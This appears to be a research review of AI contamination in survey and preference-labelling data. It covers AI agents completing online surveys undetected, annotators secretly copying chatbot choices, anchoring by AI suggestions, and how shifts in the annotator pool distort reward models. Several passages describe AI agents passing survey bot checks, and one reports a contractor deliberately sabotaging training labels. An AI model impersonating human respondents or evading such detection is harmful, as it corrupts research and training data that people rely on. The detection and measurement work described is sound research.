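Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in 2025 that an AI agent could complete online surveys undetected by existing methods. "We can no longer trust that survey responses are coming from real people," he says in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026).

In April 2026, a study funded by Prolific estimated how often AI agents answer online surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. The study's abstract, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, instead lists 13 samples from ten platforms and gives a range of 11–16% for MTurk.

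Most of the flagged responses were bad, with inconsistent answers and poor comprehension. When the researchers ran chatbots through the survey, the chatbots beat human participants on nearly every measure. The researchers concluded that they had mostly caught old-fashioned scripted bots. If so, even the MTurk figure is weak evidence about AI agents.

Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to collaborate on the study. He objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and that external researchers could not verify the claims because the company had not given them access to its detection tool.

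Andrew Gordon, the lead author and a Prolific employee, replied that in a test the tool had identified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and misjudged none of the 124 completed by people. The academic co-authors said Prolific had not paid them. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon also invites Westwood to run his agent against Prolific's checks and complains that Westwood has not shared his full code.

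Gordon and several colleagues make a broader argument in a letter, *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026). They argue that finishing one survey is much easier than avoiding removal from a platform that checks identities and follows each account for months. They accuse Westwood of conflating people who get help from AI, agents that complete a survey when a person gives them the link, and agents that operate on a platform with no human involvement. PNAS, the journal that published Westwood's study, rejected the letter in May 2026. The letter discloses that Gordon works for Prolific and that Rothschild once advised it.

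The test of Prolific's tool used five agents, each of which took the survey 25 times, so it is good evidence about those five and weaker evidence about agents built differently. The tool misclassified none of the 124 people in the test, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.4%. The tool therefore can't reliably distinguish a platform with 1% agents from one with none.

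Prolific also has a financial stake. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter by Prolific's chief executive, cites the study while promoting the company's detection tool and a guarantee that refunds twice the cost of any response from an AI agent. Bradley concedes that the agents' abilities are real and will improve. The guarantee gives Prolific a reason to find agents before its customers do, but also a reason to require strong evidence before calling something an agent.

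University researchers have since reported much higher figures. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) developed tests that separated verified humans from three AI agents, and gave the tests to participants on seven platforms. According to the preprint, 6% to 41% of participants failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person.

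Some of the failures online must also be false alarms. If the tests catch every agent and misjudge people online as often as in person, the share of agents is

p = (F − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024)

where F is the share of participants who fail. A failure rate of 6% then implies that about 3.7% of participants are agents, and a rate of 41% implies about 40%. The true shares could be lower, because people online may read less carefully than people in a laboratory, and somebody who copies answers from a chatbot might fail a test meant for agents. They could be higher if the tests miss some agents.

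Even 3.7% is several times the rate the Prolific-funded study found outside MTurk. Both results could be right, since the two studies used different tests and different sets of platforms. In both, the rate varied enormously between platforms, and some platforms had few automated respondents.

Xu and Malkin ran a small experiment in February 2026 that suggests one reason the rate might stay low for now. They asked three commercial browser agents to fill in their drone survey 90 times each. Gemini refused every time, Claude completed 35 surveys and Perplexity completed 28. In all but two of the 63 completed surveys, the agent answered that it had used AI. But the experiment covers only the products' default behaviour in one month, and somebody determined to automate paid work would not have to use these products.

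Many preference labels now come from workforces that are harder for bots to join than open survey platforms. A vendor may interview its experts, check their degrees and sign contracts with them. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, rates supervised and identity-vetted settings as lower risk, but notes that nobody has independently validated the platforms' countermeasures against determined opponents. In expert preference data, real annotators using chatbots seem a more likely problem than bots posing as annotators.

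### What researchers and vendors have noticed

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing, between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred of them had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, and 44 of those had noticed AI-generated responses. That 44% is the share of researchers who noticed at least one case, so it can't be compared with estimates of how many workers use AI. The share also depends on how much data each researcher has handled. Among researchers with more than five years of experience, 60% had noticed AI use.

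The group overlaps with the people who build preference datasets, since 58 of the 100 had used crowdworkers to evaluate model output. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 41 had expected it and 31 had taken precautions, most often warnings and attention checks. Of the ten who had expected the problem and done nothing, five did not know what precautions to take. The abstract can be read as saying that this was true of half of all those affected.

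Of the 44 who found suspect responses, more than half excluded them, about a quarter kept them with a label, and six kept them with no special treatment. Later users of those unlabeled datasets could not tell which answers were in doubt.

The researchers relied most on writing style and unusually fast completion, each of which 28 of the 44 mentioned. Speed is a doubtful guide, since people who admitted using AI in the 2023 Prolific experiment finished 21.9% faster than the rest, while suspected users in Xu and Malkin's study took longer. Their median was about ten minutes against six, though the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

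Evidence from commercial annotation is more anecdotal but closer to preference labelling. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reports that several contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for using AI. Contractors on these projects do tasks such as rating and critiquing ChatGPT's responses, and a single project can involve more than ten thousand of them. One contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

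Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, which told him that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. It did not say how many people it had removed. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, so his report shows that some screened, paid experts use AI without disclosing it, but not how often this happens. An internal document he obtained tells reviewers not to use AI detectors because they are unreliable, so dismissals depend partly on reviewers' judgment. Some contractors who used AI will have gone unnoticed, and some of those dismissed may have written their own work.

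A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, said they sometimes chose between responses at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. No AI was involved, but this is the only account in Cox's report that is clearly about choosing between responses rather than written work.

A little of this does limited damage. Suppose 80% of diligent annotators prefer response A. If 5% of the pool chooses at random and another 5% always picks the response that most people reject, A's share falls to 74.5%, still a clear majority, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry difference falls from 1.386 to about 1.07. The same habits would matter more if they spread through the pool during a project, because preferences in the later waves would then appear weaker.

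### Choices between two responses

There appears to be no published estimate of how often annotators ask an AI which of two responses to choose. All the prevalence studies above tested for AI use in written answers. Their methods depend on text or on the act of pasting it, so they don't work on preference labels, which are single clicks.

Xu and Malkin's survey comes closest, because it included multiple-choice questions. Suspected AI users gave significantly different answers from everyone else on six of nine questions about opinions and experience. For instance, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces. Xu and Malkin say they cannot tell whether a chatbot chose these answers or people clicked carelessly. The comparison is also largely one between platforms, because 41 of the 46 suspected users were on MTurk, while nearly everyone else was on Prolific.

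Careless clicking seems to explain at least part of the difference. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question to check whether people had understood a paragraph. Three leading chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9% of the others. In the keystroke studies, people who outsourced their written answers were also less consistent on questionnaires. Both results are consistent with people using a chatbot for written answers and clicking carelessly through the rest.

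In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) examined non-written responses, namely the reaction times of 39 Prolific participants in an attention experiment. They found several participants whose patterns resembled simulated data more than human performance. The simulated data came from a simple statistical simulation rather than a real AI agent, so the resemblance is little more than a reason to investigate further.

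*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to detect AI use on MultiPref, which has separate crowd and expert labels. The researchers point out that methods for recognising AI-written text don't suit discrete labels. They tried peer prediction, which scores annotators by how their answers relate to one another's. They simulated AI users by replacing some annotators' labels with a model's, and treated all the original labels as honest human work. The experiment therefore does not measure how many of MultiPref's annotators used AI.

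It does show why agreement with an AI is weak evidence that an annotator used one. Before any correction, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other. An honest annotator may therefore often agree with a chatbot, and one who copies a chatbot may score above average in a project that rates annotators by agreement with their peers.

Undisclosed AI use is one possible explanation for Jha's finding that three LLM judges agreed more with MultiPref's crowdworkers than with its experts. If crowdworkers copied their choices from a chatbot more often than experts did, their labels would be closer to the judges'. But the judges may instead have learned crowd preferences from their training data, as Jha suggests, and we can't tell from the labels which explanation is right.

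Annotators could use AI much less for pairwise choices than for writing, because a chatbot saves a summariser several minutes, whereas an annotator in a hurry can simply click. The published version of the 2023 Prolific study nevertheless predicts that crowdworkers will soon use AI for multiple-choice questions, if they don't already. Use could be high on the hardest comparisons. Someone who has to judge two long programs, or check a page of medical claims, can save a lot of effort by asking an AI, and has more reason to do so if continued work depends on accuracy. If annotators turn to AI because a task is difficult, they would use it most on the comparisons for which developers hire experts.

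Copied labels also damage a dataset differently from careless ones. Suppose annotators copy 9% of a project's labels from one chatbot, and its choice differs from the choice they would have made on 30% of those comparisons. Only 2.7% of the labels change. Random clicks pull every comparison towards an even split, but the copied labels all move towards a single model's preferences, including any bias towards long answers or its own style.

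## AI suggestions built into the annotation task

Some projects show annotators AI suggestions as part of the task. The labels may follow the AI as closely as if annotators had secretly copied it, but the project knows what each person saw and can measure the effect. Most of the evidence comes from fact-checking, code review and text tagging, and only a little from preference labels.

### How AI enters the task

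In the simplest arrangement, called pre-annotation or pre-labelling, a model labels each item and a person checks the label. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) describe this as faster and cheaper than human labelling, but warn that it can lead people to trust the machine too much. In a preference project, a model would compare the two responses, the screen would highlight the model's choice, and the annotator would confirm or change it. If the project stored only the final choice, nobody could tell whether the annotator had weighed the responses or just clicked "confirm".

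A critique leaves the annotator's choice more open. The model comments on the faults it finds in a response, and the annotator reads these comments before judging the response.

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, an LLM wrote a short profile of each comparison, covering the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, what the user probably wanted, and how to choose between the responses. Such a profile can influence the standard that annotators apply even if it recommends neither response.

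Routing divides the comparisons between people and a model. The model labels every comparison with a confidence score, the project accepts the high-confidence labels, and annotators judge the rest. Annotators don't have to see the model's answers. A project that introduces routing between two waves of annotation may shift most of its labelling to a model, even if every annotator stays.

### Separating help from over-reliance

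Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer they see. Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when one's own judgment would have been better. Annotators also agree more with an AI that is helping them, so a high rate of agreement does not prove either anchoring or over-reliance.

To separate these effects, researchers can randomly choose who sees the suggestions and make some of the suggestions wrong. Suppose a share q of the suggestions is right. If a right suggestion raises annotators' accuracy by g and a wrong one lowers it by l, the overall change is

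qg − (1 − q)l

If a correct suggestion raises accuracy by 5 points (g) and an incorrect one lowers it by 30 (l), a tool that is right 90% of the time raises accuracy by 1.5 points overall, while one that is right 80% of the time lowers it by 2 points. The same tool can therefore raise accuracy on easy items and lower it on hard ones.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) ran such a test with 169 psychology students. The students classified 60 images of simulated tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. About half of them also saw recommendations from a fictitious AI, which was right on 50 images and wrong on ten. On those ten, students with the AI made 2.21 errors on average, compared with 0.69 for the others, although they could have found the right answer by looking at the image.

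Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas emissions tables. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and put in the mistakes deliberately. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that they had to understand the rules to spot. Every participant saw suggestions, so the 31% may reflect the difficulty of the rules more than the influence of the AI.

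Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more of the mistakes, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic traits did. A change of annotator pool can therefore also affect the labels by changing how much the annotators trust AI. Two pools that give identical labels when working without AI could give different ones when reviewing the same AI suggestions. Records of the annotators' ages and nationalities would not reveal this difference in trust.

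People also rejected fewer suggestions when the form required them to enter the correct figure after each rejection. They missed more of the AI's mistakes but overrode fewer of its correct answers, so accuracy changed little. A preference project that requires a written reason only when an annotator disagrees with the AI would create the same incentive to agree. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference.

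It is less certain that reviewers become more trusting as they work. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a "rubber-stamp effect", in which tired reviewers gradually start to accept the AI's labels passively, and recommends rewarding annotators for finding errors in them. But *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that acceptance rates were stable in two groups of student annotators, going from 73% to 72% in one and from 68% to 69% in the other. The researchers concluded that the students remained critical. The stable rates are evidence against growing trust, but they don't show that the students were critical, because students who relied too heavily on the suggestions from the start would also have had stable rates.

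### Suggestions on subjective tasks

The largest shift comes from a task where several answers may be reasonable. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to tag quotations from community conversations, mainly about vaccination and life during the pandemic in New York. Five people tagged each of 200 quotations without help. Other groups of five tagged the same quotations after seeing GPT-4's tags, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

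The majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's tags without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them. Unanimous support for GPT-4's tags rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the form highlighted the tags in advance. A project that tracks agreement between annotators would probably have recorded this as an improvement in quality, even though all five annotators had seen the same suggestion.

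The suggestions also changed the apparent results of the research. By majority vote, unaided annotators applied one tag, for people who based their vaccination decision on data, to four quotations, while annotators who had seen GPT-4's text suggestions applied it to 19. When the researchers used the unaided labels as the correct answers, GPT-4's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.47. The same GPT-4 model scored 0.79 against the assisted labels, because its suggestions had moved those labels closer to its own answers.

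Annotators spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quotation with suggestions, compared with 54 seconds without them, although part of the extra time went on a question about how useful the suggestions were. They also reported more confidence with suggestions. Their results on simple checks of understanding did not change significantly, so the shift does not seem to come from people who had stopped reading altogether.

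Schroeder and colleagues could not determine how much of the shift was an improvement, because the task had no independent correct answer. Preference labels have the same problem, but researchers could recommend response A to a random half of the annotators and response B to the other half. Because the recommendations would be unrelated to the quality of the responses, any difference in A's win rate between the two halves would measure how much the recommendations influenced annotators. None of the experiments described here did this with preference comparisons.

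The closest evidence comes from *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), in which researchers swapped annotators' recorded preferences and the annotators did not notice, a failure called choice blindness. If people can accept the opposite of their own choice, asking them to confirm an AI's choice is a weak safeguard.

A better safeguard is to collect the annotator's own answer before showing the AI's, and to store both. The project can then compare the answers annotators gave before seeing the AI's suggestion for that item with labels from earlier waves. This does not remove the AI's influence. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. They changed it on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and on 0.3%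 of those where it agreed.

### Critiques that help people find errors

The case for assistance is strongest where an answer contains faults that people would otherwise miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. To create training examples, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had done. Other contractors then reviewed code either alone or with an editable critique from the model already filled in. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

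Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself, but more than contractors working alone. So the contractors helped mainly by removing imaginary bugs.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one annotator had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the model flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator gave a "flawless" answer a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

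The gap between 24% and 6% shows that the critic helped find answers to recheck, but it overstates the effect of reading a critique because the critic had selected suspicious answers for the first group, and those were probably worse to begin with. Showing half of the reviewers the same suspicious answers without the critique would have isolated the critique's effect. McAleese and colleagues also did not train a model on assisted labels to see if the model improved. They warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own, which could make the trained model worse.

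Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the related worry that annotators might always defer to an AI that has "spoon-fed" them a persuasive explanation. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of help have this effect. They asked ten groups of Prolific participants whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output, such as its search results, reasoning, verdict or confidence.

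The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure and was right only 60.5% of the time. Showing people the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than the unaided group when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages worked better. When the AI was right, people given this material were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for the unaided group. When it was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5%. These figures imply an overall gain of about six percentage points, although averages elsewhere in the paper put it at four.

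Annotation tools should supply material that annotators can check, without the AI's verdict. This is easier for facts than for preferences. An annotator can use a web page to check whether a bridge opened in 1932, but has no equivalent evidence for whether a condolence message is too formal.

### Routing comparisons between people and a model

Jain and colleagues also tested routing on 1,918 sentences, including those 280. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority vote for the rest.

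| Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people on the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw search results and quotations on those sentences | 91.3% |
| AI, with more practised but unaided people on those sentences | 90.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the result because they were more accurate on the sentences they were given. They judged 14.6% of the sentences and were right on 71.3% of them, while the AI was right on 60.5% of the same sentences. Multiplying the share of sentences given to people by their advantage on those sentences gives a gain of 1.6 points.

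The last row of the table complicates the case for adding assistance, because practice alone later raised the unaided result to 90.3%. Participants from earlier rounds could take part in the assisted round, so perhaps half of the apparent benefit of showing evidence came from practice, though the number of ratings per sentence also differed between rounds. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which may also have made routing look slightly better than it is.

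As participants gained experience, the average accuracy of unaided individuals rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped them significantly. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. A tool's effect can therefore change between waves even when a project keeps the same tool and the same annotators.

Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences, so a model's preference label is a prediction of what people would choose. Low confidence may mean that people disagree, in which case more labels will measure the split without resolving it. High confidence is a problem if the model learned from an earlier pool of annotators. Routing would keep the new annotators from seeing the comparisons on which the model was confident, so any change in their preferences there would go unnoticed.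 Sending them a random sample of those comparisons would reveal such a change.

### Evidence from preference comparisons

*Skywork-Reward-V2* tests the effect of assistance on preference data most directly. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons, and the researchers measured how much each set improved a reward model's average benchmark score, which started at 71.0. Labels based on only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. Labels made with the LLM-written profiles added 1.1 points. The full procedure, which also gave annotators search engines and AI assistants and set strict rules for checking facts and code, added 3.2 points.

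The difference between the first two results is too small to rely on, since reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The gain from the full procedure is more convincing, but it can't be credited to AI alone. Annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and test code by having an LLM run it, and either rule could have caught errors without an AI judging which response was better. A higher benchmark score also doesn't show that the labels match what the annotators would have preferred on their own.

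In a separate comparison of ways to filter the data, filtering by LLMs alone improved the score by 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. Giving the LLMs similar human-labelled comparisons as examples added 0.9 points. The project then used LLMs and reward models to extend the annotators' judgments to 26 million pairs, with no further human labelling. Replacing a few annotators in such a system can affect far more labels than they produce themselves.

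There is therefore reasonably good evidence that AI assistance helps people find bugs and helps less practised annotators check facts. It plausibly also helps with preference comparisons that depend on correctness. For tone, length or tact, the experiments show that suggestions can change people's answers, but not that the new answers are better.

### Exposure to chatbots when no tool is open

An AI can keep influencing people after they stop using it. In a second experiment by Vicente and Matute, 199 people classified 60 tissue images, and about half of the people used the biased AI. Everyone then classified another 25 images without it. People who had used the AI kept making the same kind of error. After a project removes a faulty tool, its annotators may therefore not immediately go back to labeling as they did before. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduce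 this effect.

Everyday chatbot use might also change what annotators like, even if their project has never shown them a suggestion. No published study appears to have followed annotators for months to test this. The closest direct evidence comes from ordinary users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager to build a relationship.

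After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was four points, as ratings of the warmer versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the colder ones had risen by 0.19. Throughout the month, users found the warmer versions no more helpful than the colder ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used to train AI overestimate how much people will like warmth in the long run.

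This is good evidence that exposure changes taste, but annotators' work differs in important ways. Each participant used only one version and rated whole conversations, whereas annotators compare responses side by side and may see the output of many models. Participants also talked about their own feelings or politics, and they had no guidelines to apply.

If annotators react the same way, turnover would affect the labels even when newcomers resemble the people they replace. A stable pool would gradually give less credit for warmth, while a pool with many new members would keep crediting it because they would still find it novel. The effect should be weaker in projects that ask which response is more helpful rather than which one people enjoy more.

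## How a changed pool alters labels, reward models and trained models

Whatever causes drift, its effect on the labels follows from a weighted average. Suppose a pool contains several groups. Group g supplies a share w_g of the labels in a wave, and its members pick response A over response B with probability p_g. The share of labels that favour A is then

p̄ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where the weights add up to 1. If crowdworkers choose A 60% of the time and experts choose it 40% of the time, a wave with three crowd labels for every expert label gives A a win rate of 55%. A wave with the opposite mix gives it 45%. A has gone from winning to losing, although no annotator has changed their mind.

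The groups can be defined by how the labels were made, not only by demographics. One group might be labels made at the end of a long shift and another might be labels copied from a chatbot. A single person can contribute to both in one day, and the weights are based on the number of labels in each group rather than the number of people.

### Random answers shrink a lead

Suppose 80% of attentive annotators prefer A, and a share r of the labels are random clicks, which favour A half the time. Then

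p̄ = 0.8(1 − r) + 0.5r

With 10% random answers, A wins 77% of the labels, and with 30% it wins 71%. On the Elo scale, a win rate p corresponds to a lead of 400 log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points. If A and B are two models under evaluation, A's lead is about 241 points with no random answers, 210 with 10% and 156 with 30%. A rise in random answers from 10% to 30% would therefore reduce A's lead by 54 points with no change in either model.

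Random answers can't turn a majority into a minority, except by chance in a small sample. But they shrink large Bradley-Terry score differences proportionally more than small ones. With 30% random answers, a true win rate of 60% falls to 57%, which cuts the score difference by 30%. A true win rate of 95% falls to 81.5%, which cuts the difference in half. Because the reduction varies, multiplying every score by the same constant would not restore the original differences.

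Careless answers also make labels less informative. If a fraction r of the answers are random, a project needs about 1/(1 − r)² times as many labels to detect a slight preference with the same confidence, or roughly twice as many when r is 30%.

### Copied answers can reverse a majority

Now suppose people prefer the shorter of two responses 55% of the time, but the AI they consult picks the shorter one only 20% of the time. If annotators copy a share c of their labels from it,

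p̄ = 0.55(1 − c) + 0.20c = 0.55 − 0.35c

The share of labels favouring the shorter response falls to 50% when annotators copy one label in seven. If they copy more, most labels favour the longer response, and a reward model trained on them will reward length even though most people prefer brevity.

The share of copied labels needed to erase a majority preference depends on how divided people are and how far the AI's preferences are from theirs. If 80% of people preferred the shorter response, annotators would have to copy half their labels from the same AI before that majority disappeared. Copying is therefore most likely to erase a majority when people are closely divided.

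| Share of labels copied | Labels favouring the shorter response | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 50.5% |
| One in seven | 50% | 50.7% |
| 30% | 44.5% | 53.5% |
| Half | 37.5% | 61.1% |

### Why agreement can rise as the labels get worse

The last column of the table rises while the labels move away from what people prefer. When annotators copy half their labels, there is a one-in-four chance that two annotators have both copied on a given comparison, and then they always agree. There is a one-in-two chance that only one of them has copied, in which case they agree 47% of the time. Otherwise both have chosen for themselves, and they agree 50.5% of the time. Together,

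0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.47 + 0.25 × 0.505 = 0.611

This calculation assumes that annotators decide independently when to copy the AI, and that they copy no more often on hard comparisons than on easy ones. It also assumes that everyone who consults the AI about a comparison gets the same answer. In the calculation, an annotator who doesn't copy has a 55% chance of picking the shorter response on every comparison, whatever the AI or the other annotator picks.

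Real annotators agree more on easy comparisons, so agreement usually starts well above 50%, as it did among InstructGPT's contractors. Chatbots also vary their answers. If every query produced a fresh answer with the same 20% chance of favouring the shorter response, two annotators who copied the chatbot would agree only 68% of the time, and overall agreement would rise to 53% instead of 61%. Agreement rises most when many annotators use one model that answers consistently.

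Agreement is therefore a misleading sign of quality when annotators share a source of answers. It has also risen by only 0.2 percentage points when the majority disappears, so it gives almost no warning of that tipping point.

If some annotators copy from chatbots, selecting annotators by their agreement with a model would favour the copiers. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used such a rule to drop a crowdworker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time, far less often than the other workers' did. The decision was reasonable, because random clicking would produce the same match rate.

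Zhang and colleagues simulated cheating on MultiPref. Up to 20% of annotators copied GPT-4, and similar numbers answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They scored each annotator by agreement with peers. An honest annotator outscored a simulated cheater about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the worst tenth of the simulated pools, the figure was 40% or less, so cheaters usually scored higher.

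Their alternative takes comparisons that GPT-4 labeled the same way and checks whether two annotators' labels match more often on the same comparison than on different ones. Annotators who copy GPT-4 match in both cases, so they get little credit. This method ranked the honest annotator higher 85% of the time.

The method also relies on independence assumptions. It can guard against every form of cheating only if the project's sample of AI labels accounts for all the correlation between the answers that different annotators get from chatbots. Zhang and colleagues found that it did not, even when all the answers came from one model. A weaker condition generally held when the project sampled from the same model as the cheaters. After allowing for the AI's labels, people's choices were more closely related to each other than to a chatbot's. This is enough to catch people who copy or guess on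 some comparisons, but not people who blend their own judgment with the AI's.

### What a reward model learns from a mixture

A standard reward model is not given the annotator's identity, so it must give each response one score for everybody. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the labels but is missing from the model's input. Its examples include the annotator's identity and the date of the comparison.

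Bradley-Terry training provably ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give any response any score.

Borda count ranks responses by their average win rate against the others, so a change in the mix of annotators can reverse the ranking of two responses even if the majority preference between them stays the same. Suppose one group ranks three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and another ranks them B, C, A. If the first group supplies 60% of the labels, A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average win rate is 70%, and the reward model scores it highest. If the first group's share rises to 70%, A's average rises to 70% and B's falls to 65%, so A scores highest. A project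 that tracked only the comparison between A and B would have had no reason to expect this reversal, because most annotators preferred A both times.

The next stage of training can magnify small shifts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that when annotators' preference for a response rises from 50% to 53%, the best-fitting reward difference rises by about 0.12. When developers then train the language model on these rewards, they add a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. At the theoretical optimum, a change of Δr in the reward difference multiplies the odds of producing one response rather than the other by

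e^(Δr/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, a change of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 1.13. If λ is 0.1, it multiplies them by about 3.3, so two responses that the model would otherwise have produced equally often now appear in a ratio of 77 to 23. A three-point shift in the labels has become a 27-point shift in behaviour.

This hypothetical example shows the upper end of the effect, because developers often stop training before the optimum and a reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons rarely reproduces the shift in any one of them exactly.

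Random answers instead shrink the reward differences in the same formula, so with the same penalty the language model moves less towards the preferred responses. They do less harm if developers use the reward model only to pick the best of several responses, because that choice depends on the order of the scores, not their size.

### When annotators and responses change together

So far, the responses have stayed the same while the pool changed. In real projects, the two usually change together, as they did in Llama 2's weekly batches.

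Suppose crowdworkers labelled the early responses and experts labelled the later ones. Both groups compared a detailed response with a brief one, and the table shows how often each group chose the detailed one.

| | Early responses | Later responses |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 60% | No labels |
| Experts | No labels | 75% |

Perhaps experts value detail more than crowdworkers do, and would have chosen the more detailed response 75% of the time in the first wave too. Or perhaps the later model adds more useful detail, and crowdworkers would also have chosen the more detailed response 75% of the time. The labels fit both explanations equally well. A reward model trained only on the text, with no information about the annotators, will learn to give detail more weight in responses written in the later model's style. If the difference came from the experts' taste, that weighting is wrong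 for crowdworkers and perhaps for users.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes confounding in preference data, which occurs when a hidden factor influences both what people see and how they judge it. In its example, medical experts ask more technical questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. In a dataset collected in waves, the date can be a confounder too, because it determines both who labels and which responses they see.

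This problem arises only if the pools differ in which features they reward. A difference in strictness alone does not cause it, because preference labels compare responses with each other.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used Anthropic's 2022 dataset to test the effects of confounding. Its annotators judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, so the researchers used synthetic labels for the missing combinations. They trained reward models that received the objective as an input. When the training data paired each objective only with its usual prompts, the models did well on those combinations, but their accuracy on the others fell to just below 55%. Accuracy improved as the training data included more examples that paired an objective with the other objective's prompts. Changes to the models' design also helped, but no design worked without such examples.

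Here, the hidden factor was a difference in instructions, not annotators, and half the combinations had simulated labels. The experiment is good evidence that reward models handle complete confounding badly, but it does not estimate how much confounding results from drift.

In a second experiment, they raised the correlation between two features of the responses, truthfulness and following instructions, from 0 to 0.9. Accuracy on new comparisons of the same kind barely changed, falling from 69.3% to 67.6%. Accuracy fell further, from 64.5% to 57.8%, on comparisons where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. A developer who tests a reward model on held-out labels from the same waves would therefore miss most of this drop.

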